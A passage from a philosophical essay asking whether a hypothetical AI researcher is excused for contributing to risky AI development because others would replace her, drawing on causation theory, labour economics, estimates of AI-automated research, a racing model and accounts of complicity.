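Kagan thought that people seldom know for certain that their act will make no difference. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, replies that buyers and sellers often do. A rich warlord who arms child soldiers buys as many guns as his strategy and the number of available children require. If one dealer refuses to supply him, another will. The price may rise a little, but he will probably spend less on his own luxuries and buy the same number of guns. Dealers in highly addictive drugs are in a similar position. So are people who buy stolen goods or natural resources from conflict regions, because the sellers will sell the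 same amount over a range of prices. Economists call such demand or supply inelastic. Venkatesh goes further than Pinkert, describing such cases as very common in market economies.

If AI companies want a fixed number of researchers whatever the salary, Ana's departure raises salaries slightly and someone else takes her place. If only a fixed number of people can do the work, her departure leaves the industry one researcher short. In a simple textbook model of the labour market, the number employed falls by d/(d + s) when one person withdraws, where d measures how strongly employers respond to pay and s how strongly other workers do. If both groups respond equally strongly, the industry loses half a researcher for each one who leaves. The model doesn't establish which of these situations Ana is in.

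Pinkert does not think this kind of knowledge absolves everyone. He imagines two factory owners on the same river, each with 100 workers. Either factory's waste is enough to kill all the fish, which 100 people downstream depend on. If both owners pollute, 200 people keep their livelihoods. If only one produces cleanly, he goes out of business, and only the other's 100 workers keep their livelihoods. If both produce cleanly, all 300 people keep theirs. Each owner would pollute even if the other stopped, and each knows this about the other. Neither can do any good by stopping, so an act-consequentialist finds nothing wrong with what either does.

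Pinkert agrees that each owner acts rightly, but thinks any fault lies in what each would do if the other produced cleanly. He argues that people ought to do what is best as things are, and also ought to be people who would do what is best if others acted differently. He treats this second demand as a requirement of good character. An owner who would stop polluting if the other did meets this requirement, even while he pollutes.

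This suggests that Ana could test her reasoning by asking whether she would leave if nobody were waiting to replace her. If she would stay anyway, the successor isn't her reason for staying. Pinkert's demand works best where people can see and respond to one another's choices. When both owners must decide at the same time, neither can adjust to what the other does, so Pinkert has to rely on what each has reason to expect of the other.

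### Causes that were not needed

People also deny responsibility after harm has occurred by saying that someone else would have done the work. The but-for test, the simplest test of causation in law, seems to support them. It counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, Ana was not a cause of the disaster if it would have happened without her.

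The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the result needs. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2003) describes a candidate who wins an election by eleven votes to none. Removing any one vote would not have changed the result, so by this test no voter helped to cause it. By the same test, neither shooter in Parfit's Case One caused the death. The paper also uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if she hadn't thrown. The test implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, which is plainly false.

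In such cases, the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test counts an act as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without the act. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two could have managed. Any two of the walkers are a sufficient set, and neither member of the pair could have lifted the tree alone. Each walker belongs to such a pair and so helped to cause the rescue, although no particular walker was needed.

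Suppose that 4,500 researchers took part in the race and that any 4,000 were enough for the disaster. Ana and 3,999 of her colleagues were a sufficient set, and that set would not have been sufficient without her. Her work was therefore a cause of the disaster by the NESS test, and so was everybody else's.

Ana's would-be successor doesn't change this, because he did none of the work. One might object that his readiness to step in was also a condition that held. Braham and van Hees discuss this difficulty using a case in which one assassin poisons a man in the morning, while a second has resolved to shoot him in the afternoon, but only if the first hasn't poisoned him. The second assassin's plan was enough to ensure the death, so if plans count, the NESS test makes him a cause even though he never fired. Braham and van Hees find this counterintuitive, and conclude that the test should cover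 what people did and not what they would have done. On that reading, Ana cannot attribute any of the causation to the people who applied for her job.

### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test doesn't distinguish a voter in a landslide from a voter in a close election. Chockler and Halpern therefore propose measuring an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome. If the act is a cause of the outcome, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act pivotal. If it is not a cause, the degree is 0.

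- In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch sides before any one vote becomes pivotal. So k = 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6.
- In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already pivotal. So k = 0, and each winning voter's degree is 1. The losers get 0.
- If three AI companies each do enough to cause a harm by themselves, two of them would have to hold back before the third became pivotal. So k = 2, and each company's degree is 1/3.

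The degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second. For the companies they add up to 1, but only because each company was enough on its own. With 4,500 researchers and a threshold of 4,000, another 500 people would have had to stop before Ana became pivotal, so her degree is 1/501.

The measure gives less clear results for replacement. In Suzy's case, we might hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Her throw is then pivotal without any other change, so her degree is 1. But Billy never misses, so we might reject a case in which he throws and misses as unrealistic, and suppose instead that he didn't throw. That counts as one change, which lowers her degree to 1/2. Billy's degree is 0 either way. Suppose that a harm depended on somebody doing Ana's job, and that one other person was ready to take over. Her degree is likewise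 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may hold fixed the fact that the other person did no work. By the second method, ten willing successors would reduce it to 1/11. It is hard to believe that the number of people willing to replace her makes so much difference to her responsibility for what she did.

Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The American rule of full liability that Eggleston cited does not reduce a person's liability in this way. The basic formula also does not account for how much each person contributed. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, and another dumps 100, both get the same degree of responsibility for the collapse. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights for such cases, and Ana would need them to compare her responsibility with that of the head of her laboratory.

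On this account, a person's degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility, given what she believed before she acted. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, one rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Ana thought it equally likely that the disaster needed all 4,500 researchers and that it needed only 4,000, her degree of blame would be (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/501), or just over a half. A lawyer might judge her by what she should have believed, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for the high blood pressure that makes it fatal.

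### A reasonable way to keep out of it

Chockler and Halpern designed their definitions to leave out what else a person could have done, whereas Braham and van Hees include it. They hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a cause of the outcome by the NESS test, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. She had such an opportunity if some reasonable alternative would have made her a cause of the outcome in fewer of the situations that could realistically have arisen, even if she could not have prevented it.

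Braham and van Hees apply this to two snipers in the position of Parfit's shooters. The first could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death, so they hold him responsible. They say the same about herders who ruin a common pasture. No herder could have saved it alone, but all of them are responsible if each one's grazing was a cause of the damage and each could reasonably have grazed fewer animals.

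Much depends on what can reasonably be expected of a person. On this view, a driver who gives up his car to an armed robber is excused, even if the robber then uses it in a raid that injures people, and a herder is not expected to let his family starve. George, who has poor health and small children, might claim a similar excuse if he took the job, but Ana could hardly do so if she had other good offers.

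Braham and van Hees also question the philosopher Philip Pettit's claim that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. In his example, three employees must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. All three oppose it, because one thinks there is no serious danger, another that the device won't work, and the third that the loss of pay is too great. But they have to vote on those three questions separately, and on each one two of the three vote in favor of the device, so the pay cut goes through. Braham and van Hees reply that all three are responsible if they could reasonably have voted against their honest opinions, and that Pettit is right if they couldn't. Similarly, a committee at an AI company that voted separately on whether a model was safe, useful and ready could approve a release that every member opposed.

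### From past responsibility to present choice

Ana has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether there will be a disaster. Braham and van Hees say that their account concerns only what has already happened, and they do not measure how responsible each person is. Chockler and Halpern do provide a measure, but it would make a strange guide to action. With 4,500 researchers in the race, Ana's degree of responsibility is 1/501. She could reduce it to 1/1,001 by persuading 500 more people to join, which would make the disaster no less likely. Her degree of responsibility would also be the same whether the race led to a million deaths or to a broken bottle.

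She might instead aim not to be a cause at all. George can achieve that by refusing the job, but then the weapons research goes faster. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) sees a related fault in Braham and van Hees's account, which he reads as asking people to minimise the chance that they cause the outcome. He thinks they should first minimise the chance that the outcome happens and then, if possible, the chance that they cause it. On this ordering, George would not be responsible for the harm if he took the job to make that harm less likely.

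Ana's position is different if her successor would do exactly the same work. The disaster is then equally likely whether she stays or leaves, so the two choices differ only on the second aim. By leaving, she can avoid being a cause without making the disaster more likely, so under Beckers's definition she is responsible if she stays and the disaster happens. His definition leaves out what she would lose by leaving, which he thinks matters for blame. An act-consequentialist would ask why she should give up anything if somebody else would then cause the same deaths. The NESS test can't be used to settle that question, because it only identifies causes.

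## How much does one researcher change the pace of AI?

Ana's excuse now depends on how much of her work a company would replace if she left, and on how much that work speeds up AI. Nobody has measured either directly, but economists have studied what happens to a scientific field when one of its leaders dies early. They use early deaths because, unlike resignations, these are rarely related to how well the field is going.

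### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the coauthors of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and stayed lower. The size of the fall depended mainly on how close a coauthor's ideas were to the star's, and less on whether the two had worked in the same place or been close socially. The coauthors could not easily replace the star's intellectual help, but they still produced more than nine tenths of what they otherwise would have.

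The study measured what coauthors lost, but the star's own papers also stopped, so it does not show that a star is more than 90 per cent replaceable. Finding out whether other people made up for those papers requires looking at the whole field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this for 452 eminent life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* According to Inside Higher Ed, the scientists died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, and came from a group of about 13,000 elite scientists who made up roughly 5 per cent of the profession. The economists matched each star's subfields with similar ones that had not lost a star, and compared how the two groups changed after the death.

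The star's former collaborators published much less in the affected subfields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more, and their additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. In the working paper by Azoulay and colleagues, their output rose by 8.6 per cent on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier research and seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership while the star was alive.

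So other people did fill the gap, but with different work. If Ana were as eminent as these scientists, her departure might change which methods her field pursues more than how fast it moves. But probably nobody is waiting for her to leave before trying a new idea. Her manager can also assign her unfinished project to a colleague immediately, which no university could do with a dead professor's laboratory. The studies give good reason to doubt that one person's successors simply carry on the same work, but they don't measure how much difference an ordinary employee makes.

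### Discoveries that several people make

The double inventions that Barnett and colleagues cite, such as the telephone, are among many known cases of independent discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), described 264 that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had more.

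These lists leave out every discovery that only one person made, so they can't show how often a second person was close to making the same one. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price tried to get around this by imagining a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples are chosen by exactly one man, 184 by two, 61 by three and 368 by nobody. Pairs outnumber triples by three to one, close to Merton's ratio of 179 to 51. A world with many double discoveries could therefore also be one in which most discoveries have a single discoverer.

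Price's orchard gives a rough estimate of how much of one researcher's work others would replace. If one man drops out, the chance that none of the other 999 picks the apple he would have picked is (1 − 1/1,000)^999, or about 37 per cent, so the others replace about 63 per cent of his work. With three men for every apple, they would replace about 95 per cent. AI looks more like the second case, since several companies are looking for the same improvements with similar tools. If nobody picks an apple this season, someone may pick it next year, but the delay in the discovery still matters because the question is about pace.

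Merton also noticed that replacing one person may take many others. The physicist Lord Kelvin mentioned at least 32 of his discoveries that a total of 30 other scientists had also made independently. If Ana's employer lost someone like Kelvin, it might eventually get all the missing ideas, but not from one new recruit.

### Pay and hiring

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill defended taking a morally controversial but well-paid job to give much of the salary away, partly on the ground that somebody else would otherwise do the same work and probably keep the money. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he founded with Benjamin Todd, gave similar advice in its early years.

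Todd corrected the replaceability argument in 2015, in *Replaceability isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. An employer who loses a candidate may not find another good enough, and may leave the post empty. If somebody else does take it, that person leaves some other job undone. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job...* (2017), 80,000 Hours advised against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even where the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

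Todd's point about empty posts fits the textbook model of the labour market, in which other workers make up for only part of Ana's departure. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of researchers grows when pay rises by one per cent, and d the percentage by which companies then cut the number they want. The share of Ana that the market replaces is

s/(s + d).

To reach 90 per cent, supply has to be nine times as responsive as demand. If we assume 5,000 researchers, a salary of $500,000, s = 4.5 and d = 0.5, Ana's departure raises pay by one part in 25,000, or $20. On average, that rise attracts nine tenths of a researcher and eliminates a tenth of a post. One can think of this as a one-in-ten chance that the industry ends up one researcher smaller.

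The supply of people who write ordinary software is probably very responsive to pay, since there are millions of them. The supply of people who know how to train the largest models must be much less so. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the companies with the most computing power often poach researchers from one another, and that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. The companies with the most computing power probably also have the best researchers, so both are concentrated in a few firms.

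A company's offer of $250 million to one researcher is poor evidence of how much that person would change the pace of AI as a whole. It does suggest that the company couldn't get an equally good person for a hundredth of the price. But a company worth a trillion dollars recovers the money if the recruit raises its value by 0.025%, and that gain could come entirely at a rival's expense. When one company poaches a researcher from another, the industry still has the same number of researchers.

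It also matters where Ana's successor comes from. If a programmer leaves an advertising firm to take her post, advertising loses a programmer. If a safety researcher takes it, capabilities research replaces Ana and safety research loses someone. So Ana's resignation could raise the risk even though it slightly slows the race.

### Researchers and computing power

Even if Ana's post stayed empty, AI progress would slow by less than one five-thousandth, because it depends on computing power as well as people. Let a be the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour grows by one per cent and computing power stays the same. If a were 1, progress would be proportional to labour, and if it were 0, extra researchers would add nothing.

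Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated how much better algorithms and more computing power each contributed to progress between 2012 and 2023. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but growth in computing power accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the total improvement. We can't get the value of a from these figures, because the two contributions aren't independent. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and according to Epoch AI most of the money that AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments. Some inventions also save more computing power the more of it a company uses, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

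Guesses vary a good deal about how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research suggests in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast. If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power a, then 5^a = 2, and a is about 0.43. The essay puts the corresponding speedup at around eight times in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which makes a one third. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a boost to its staff's productivity roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If they are already four times as productive, they would have to be 40 times as productive, and a would be only 0.19. Redwood is very sceptical of that last estimate. All three estimates are about making the same people faster.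 Hiring more people probably helps less, because they have to coordinate and often try the same thing.

A survey at OpenAI gives another rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its people, to keep its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. Suppose these two losses would slow the team equally. Suppose also that doubling both people and computing power would double its progress, so that the exponent for computing power is 1 − a. Then

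0.7^(1 − a) = 0.6^a,

and a is about 0.41. On the same assumptions, the agents make the team about 23 per cent faster than it would be without them. People's answers to a hypothetical question about losing their colleagues are weak evidence, but the result is close to Redwood's guess.

One reason why a is below 1 is that other people can use a missing researcher's computers. Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. Staff made up for about 85 per cent of the fall by giving more computing power to other models. If Ana left, her colleagues would likewise run their own experiments on her share of the machines, presumably including some that had not seemed worth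 running before.

### Work that AI now does

Automation could change all of these figures. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research its model Claude was doing. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each category of task, and a separate Claude model graded each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

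OpenAI's September report says that agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour in its research organisation. A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and subtitled *The jagged frontier*, assessed how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes gives the results. In October, without human help, agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success between August and October ranged from 79 per cent for watching over training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase may not be purely a gain in ability.

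According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He said it had also contributed to a faster launch schedule.

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up progress. Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now takes none. The remaining 74 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole becomes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain is smaller if researchers spend much of the week waiting for experiments to finish. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, since the tasks that agents do badly take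 up more and more of people's time. Faster launches are also weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release models more often without their capabilities growing any faster.

Independent measurements don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But the acceleration came in April 2024, long before Claude led even 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, and roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, thought it credible that AI had begun to speed up research on algorithms but found it hard to tell by how much (METR 2026). Few of the available tests compare AI agents with people given more than a working week, and many of the problems are too simple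 to resemble work on the largest models.

This could make Ana easier to replace, or it could give her more influence. Suppose first that a day of an agent's work is worth as much as a day of a person's and that agents can take over any task. At OpenAI's ratio, people would supply 1/4.1, or 24 per cent, of the research labour. Ana's share would fall from one in 5,000 to about one in 20,500, and her employer could replace her by running a few more agents.

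Suppose instead that agents are useless without a person to direct them. Then Ana still accounts for one part in 5,000 of the total, but the total is larger, and her choices guide the work of about three agents as well as her own. This is currently closer to the truth at OpenAI for difficult tasks. In the six months before its September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

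AI agents already affect how easily researchers can be replaced, but not evenly. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix faulty experiments. Attendance has fallen because agents are good at this, and one team has stopped holding sessions. That team's members have become easier to replace in this part of their work. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use used $23,000 of AI a day, nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. If those agents do useful work, a company that lost one of these heavy users would have to find someone else who could direct them.

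People may also lose the work of choosing directions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes the engineering of a model from the research that guides it, and describes an experiment comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult moments in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. If this trend continues, Ana's influence could grow for a year or two and then shrink.

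### An estimate for Ana

If Ana is an average researcher, adding her to the industry adds one part in N to its labour, which speeds up progress by a/N. Other people would have supplied a share r of that speed-up if she had stayed out, so her own effect on the pace is

a(1 − r)/N.

Every input here is an assumption:

- a = 0.5, slightly above the guesses from Redwood and from OpenAI's survey;
- r = 0.9, which needs a very responsive supply of researchers or a crowded orchard;
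- N = 5,000, the number chosen at the outset.

The result is 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 100,000, so a year of Ana's work moves AI forward by about five minutes.

To convert minutes of acceleration into expected deaths, we need to know how much more dangerous a faster race is. Assume that if AI arrived a year sooner, the risk of a disaster that kills all eight billion people would rise by one percentage point, because there would be less time to make AI safe. A year's acceleration would then cause 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths. Ana's share for each year she works is 80 million ÷ 100,000, or 800. Here the risk rises gradually with speed, unlike in the earlier calculations of her chance of being pivotal.

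| Change to the assumptions | How much a year of her work brings AI forward | Expected deaths she adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 800 |
| Progress responds less to labour (a = 0.2) | 2 minutes | 320 |
| Others replace half of her work (r = 0.5) | 26 minutes | 4,000 |
| Others replace 99 per cent (r = 0.99) | 32 seconds | 80 |
| Others replace all of it (r = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Her successor is 20 per cent faster (r = 1.2) | −11 minutes | −1,600 |
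| She contributes ten times the average | 53 minutes | 8,000 |

The estimate is most sensitive to r. It falls by a factor of ten if 99 per cent of a researcher's work would be replaced rather than 90 per cent, and no study of scientists or wages is precise enough to distinguish the two. If r is 1 or more, Ana's excuse succeeds completely on this calculation. Coming close to 1 is not enough, because even at 0.99 there are 80 expected deaths a year to weigh against her salary.

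The one percentage point is even less certain than r. If the true figure were a thousandth of a point, 800 deaths would become 0.8. It could also be negative if a faster race leaves less time for reckless companies to catch up. Faster progress also has benefits. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, bringing it forward by five minutes would save about 60 lives. That is far fewer than the 800 deaths on the first set of assumptions, but the lives saved would outnumber the deaths if a year's acceleration added less than about 0.075 of a percentage point to the risk.

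The sign of Ana's effect can also depend on the kind of work she does. The 800 deaths she adds by speeding up AI are one ten-millionth of the world's eight billion people. If a year of her work also makes systems safer, and lowers the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 10 million beyond what her successor would have achieved, it saves lives on balance. Lowering it by 2 in 10 million, for example, would prevent 1,600 deaths.

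By the same formula, Ana would have to stay away for more than eleven years to delay a disaster by the hour discussed earlier, at five minutes a year. If the disaster were certain and only its date could change, each year away would still give eight billion people an extra five minutes each, or 80,000 years of life in total.

### Rivalry apart from speed

Two researchers who speed up AI equally can have opposite effects on its danger if they work for different companies. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain how in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), using a mathematical model that leaves out the length of the race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus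 that team's safety.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' skill and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader's choice of safety follows in a few steps:

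1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ.
2. Winning in that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
3. The runner-up will therefore cut its safety and win if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e.
4. The leader prevents this by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

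The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it is 80 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it falls to 60 per cent.

Suppose Ana adds 0.001 to the skill of whichever team she joins. With enmity of 1, she lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point if she joins the leader, because the leader can then be a little more cautious, and raises it by the same amount if she joins the runner-up. If she moves from the runner-up to the leader, the gap grows by 0.002, although the industry has as many researchers as before. The estimate of 800 deaths leaves out this effect. Ana also can't judge the effect of resigning by the industry's total alone, because if the leader fills her post by hiring from the runner-up, its lead may even grow.

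More teams make the race more dangerous. Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own, skills are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of 1/n, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. A researcher who leaves to found another competitor could therefore do more damage than one who stays, even if the new company never takes the lead.

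Knowing about rivals' progress can also increase the risk. With two teams, the same range of skills and enmity of 1, the risk averages about 67 per cent if both teams know exactly how far ahead the leader is, compared with 50 per cent if neither knows. Teams that know the race is close cut their precautions sharply, which adds more risk than a large lead removes. Companies that publish how much of their research AI has automated may therefore be increasing the risk, because their rivals can read the figures too.

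The model treats safety only as something that slows a team down. It leaves out the possibility that a researcher could find a way to make AI safe with less delay, which would weaken the trade-off between safety and speed. It also leaves out regulators and assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. If several companies reach powerful AI at nearly the same time, as they have with most recent advances, a narrow lead may be worth less than the model assumes, and teams may have less to gain from cutting safety to get one.

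## Can taking part be wrong even if it changes nothing?

Suppose other people would replace all of Ana's work just as quickly and with the same effect on safety. None of the calculations so far would then give her a reason to leave. Parfit once thought an act could be wrong merely because it belonged to a set of acts that together did harm, but he gave up this view. Other philosophers hold that people can be responsible for what they take part in even when they don't affect the outcome. They usually discuss this as complicity, which means being responsible for a wrong by other people or a group because one took part in it or contributed to it.

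### Doing one's part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gave the best-known account of this kind in his book *Complicity*. He argues against two principles, which Pauer-Studer (2018) sets out. Under the Individual Difference Principle, I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it happened. Under the Control Principle, I am accountable only for events I have control over. Ana could use either principle in her defence.

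Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, explains Kutz's alternative, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person takes part in a collective action if she acts with a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do her part in a joint project. If she fills a bucket so that her friends can wet the sand for a sandcastle, she is helping to build it. If she fills it to pour over a friend's head, she isn't.
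2. A collective action belongs to everyone who takes part in it. Each of them is what Kutz calls an inclusive author, someone who can say "we did it".
3. People are accountable for the actions that belong to them and for the consequences, intended or not.
4. So each participant is accountable for what the group does, whether or not her own part made any difference.

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. He assumes that the raids had no military value and that the firestorm would have been just as bad without any one of the crewmen. But each crewman intended to do his part in the bombing. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) concludes that the bombing is attributable to each of them and that each is accountable for it in some form. What each owes depends on his position. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*,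 thinks that nobody should accuse a crewman of homicide, but that he has a lasting moral connection with the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa did not have. He might owe regret and confession, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

Kutz also applies this kind of accountability to a smaller case. Two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The friend at the car did nothing to the flowers, but the picnic was hers too, so Kutz thinks she owes the gardener some response, such as an apology. She owes less than if she had been at fault, but more than if the harm had been nobody's fault.

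Nefsky points out that the friend at the car did nothing she ought not to have done. So showing that Ana would have something to answer for after a disaster does not show that she ought to leave now. Kutz's defenders can reply that the friend had no reason to expect any damage, whereas someone who expects a project to do harm ought to stay out of it. Nefsky expects people to disagree about this. If Ana knows in advance that her taking part won't affect the harm, being one of its authors may only leave her owing a response. She might prefer not to owe one, but that reason concerns her own position, not the people who would suffer.

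Kutz recognises that many collective harms involve no joint project, and he calls these harms unstructured. Nobody drives to work in order to help warm the planet, for example. *Participation and Degrees* (Wieland 2021) explains that for these cases Kutz appeals to participation in a way of life, meaning a background of independent activity and shared values. This is much looser than taking part in a bombing raid. It also doesn't obviously cover Parfit's two shooters if they are strangers who happen to fire at the same man. They have no joint project and neither makes a difference, but each seems at least as guilty as an airman over Dresden.

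### Contributing to what other people do

Under the NESS test, both strangers are causes of the death, and a bomber who dropped his bombs on Dresden is one of the causes of the fire. So neither case is a reason to give up on causation. In *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013), Petersson defends the causal requirement against Kutz. He argues that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that her actions and intentions help explain why it happened.

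Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, agrees. He begins with the line from Solzhenitsyn that Glover quoted, about not letting the lie come into the world with one's own help. He thinks a wrong can't come into the world through somebody who made no causal contribution to it. A principal commits the wrong, and an accomplice contributes to it by influencing what the principal does. For example, if I pay a hitman to kill my enemy, I cause the death, but the hitman is the killer.

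The hard case for Gardner is help that the wrongdoer didn't need. Suppose I lend a burglar tools and she uses them, but she would have got into the house some other way without them. Gardner counts me as having assisted her, because the tools helped. (If she had left them in her car, I would only have tried to help.) Yet my help didn't add to the number of burglaries, so it is unclear why I should have considered my effect on them.

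Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner thinks the dealer has made his own sales and prevented his competitors' sales, and can't simply offset one against the other. He has to answer for his own sales directly. He may cite the sales he prevented as a justification, but only if he sold the weapons in order to prevent those sales. Dealers who offer this excuse hardly ever sell weapons for that reason.

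An act-consequentialist will object that the same weapons reach the same buyers whatever the dealer had in mind. Gardner replies that justifying an act means showing that one did it for a good enough reason, and a fact that played no part in one's thinking can't show that. This seems right about what a person can say in his own defence. It is less convincing as a guide to what he should do next, since he could start selling weapons tomorrow in order to stop a competitor from selling them, without changing anything for the victims. But it is hard to see why anyone would sell weapons for that reason unless the competitor were worse.

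Gardner is inclined to think that everyone should care equally about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them, rather than keep their own hands clean at any cost. If kidnappers will torture a hundred people unless I torture one, he thinks I would be justified in torturing the one.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, also base complicity on contribution. They argue that a person is complicit if she knowingly contributes to a wrong, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in a common action. They don't call people who commit a wrong together complicit. According to *On complicity and compromise* (2017), their summary of the book, all such people are principals, and each bears full responsibility for the result. The Dresden crews may belong in this group, since their flights together made up the bombing.

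For people who are only complicit, Lepora and Goodin say that blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for her contribution, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on how freely the person acted and what she knew. A bank teller who helps robbers under threat is complicit, but her responsibility is zero, so she deserves no blame. Someone who does not want the wrong to happen scores zero for shared purpose but can still deserve blame through the first half of the formula. The second half oddly leaves out badness, so unless the measure of shared purpose includes it, wanting a burglary to succeed adds as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed.

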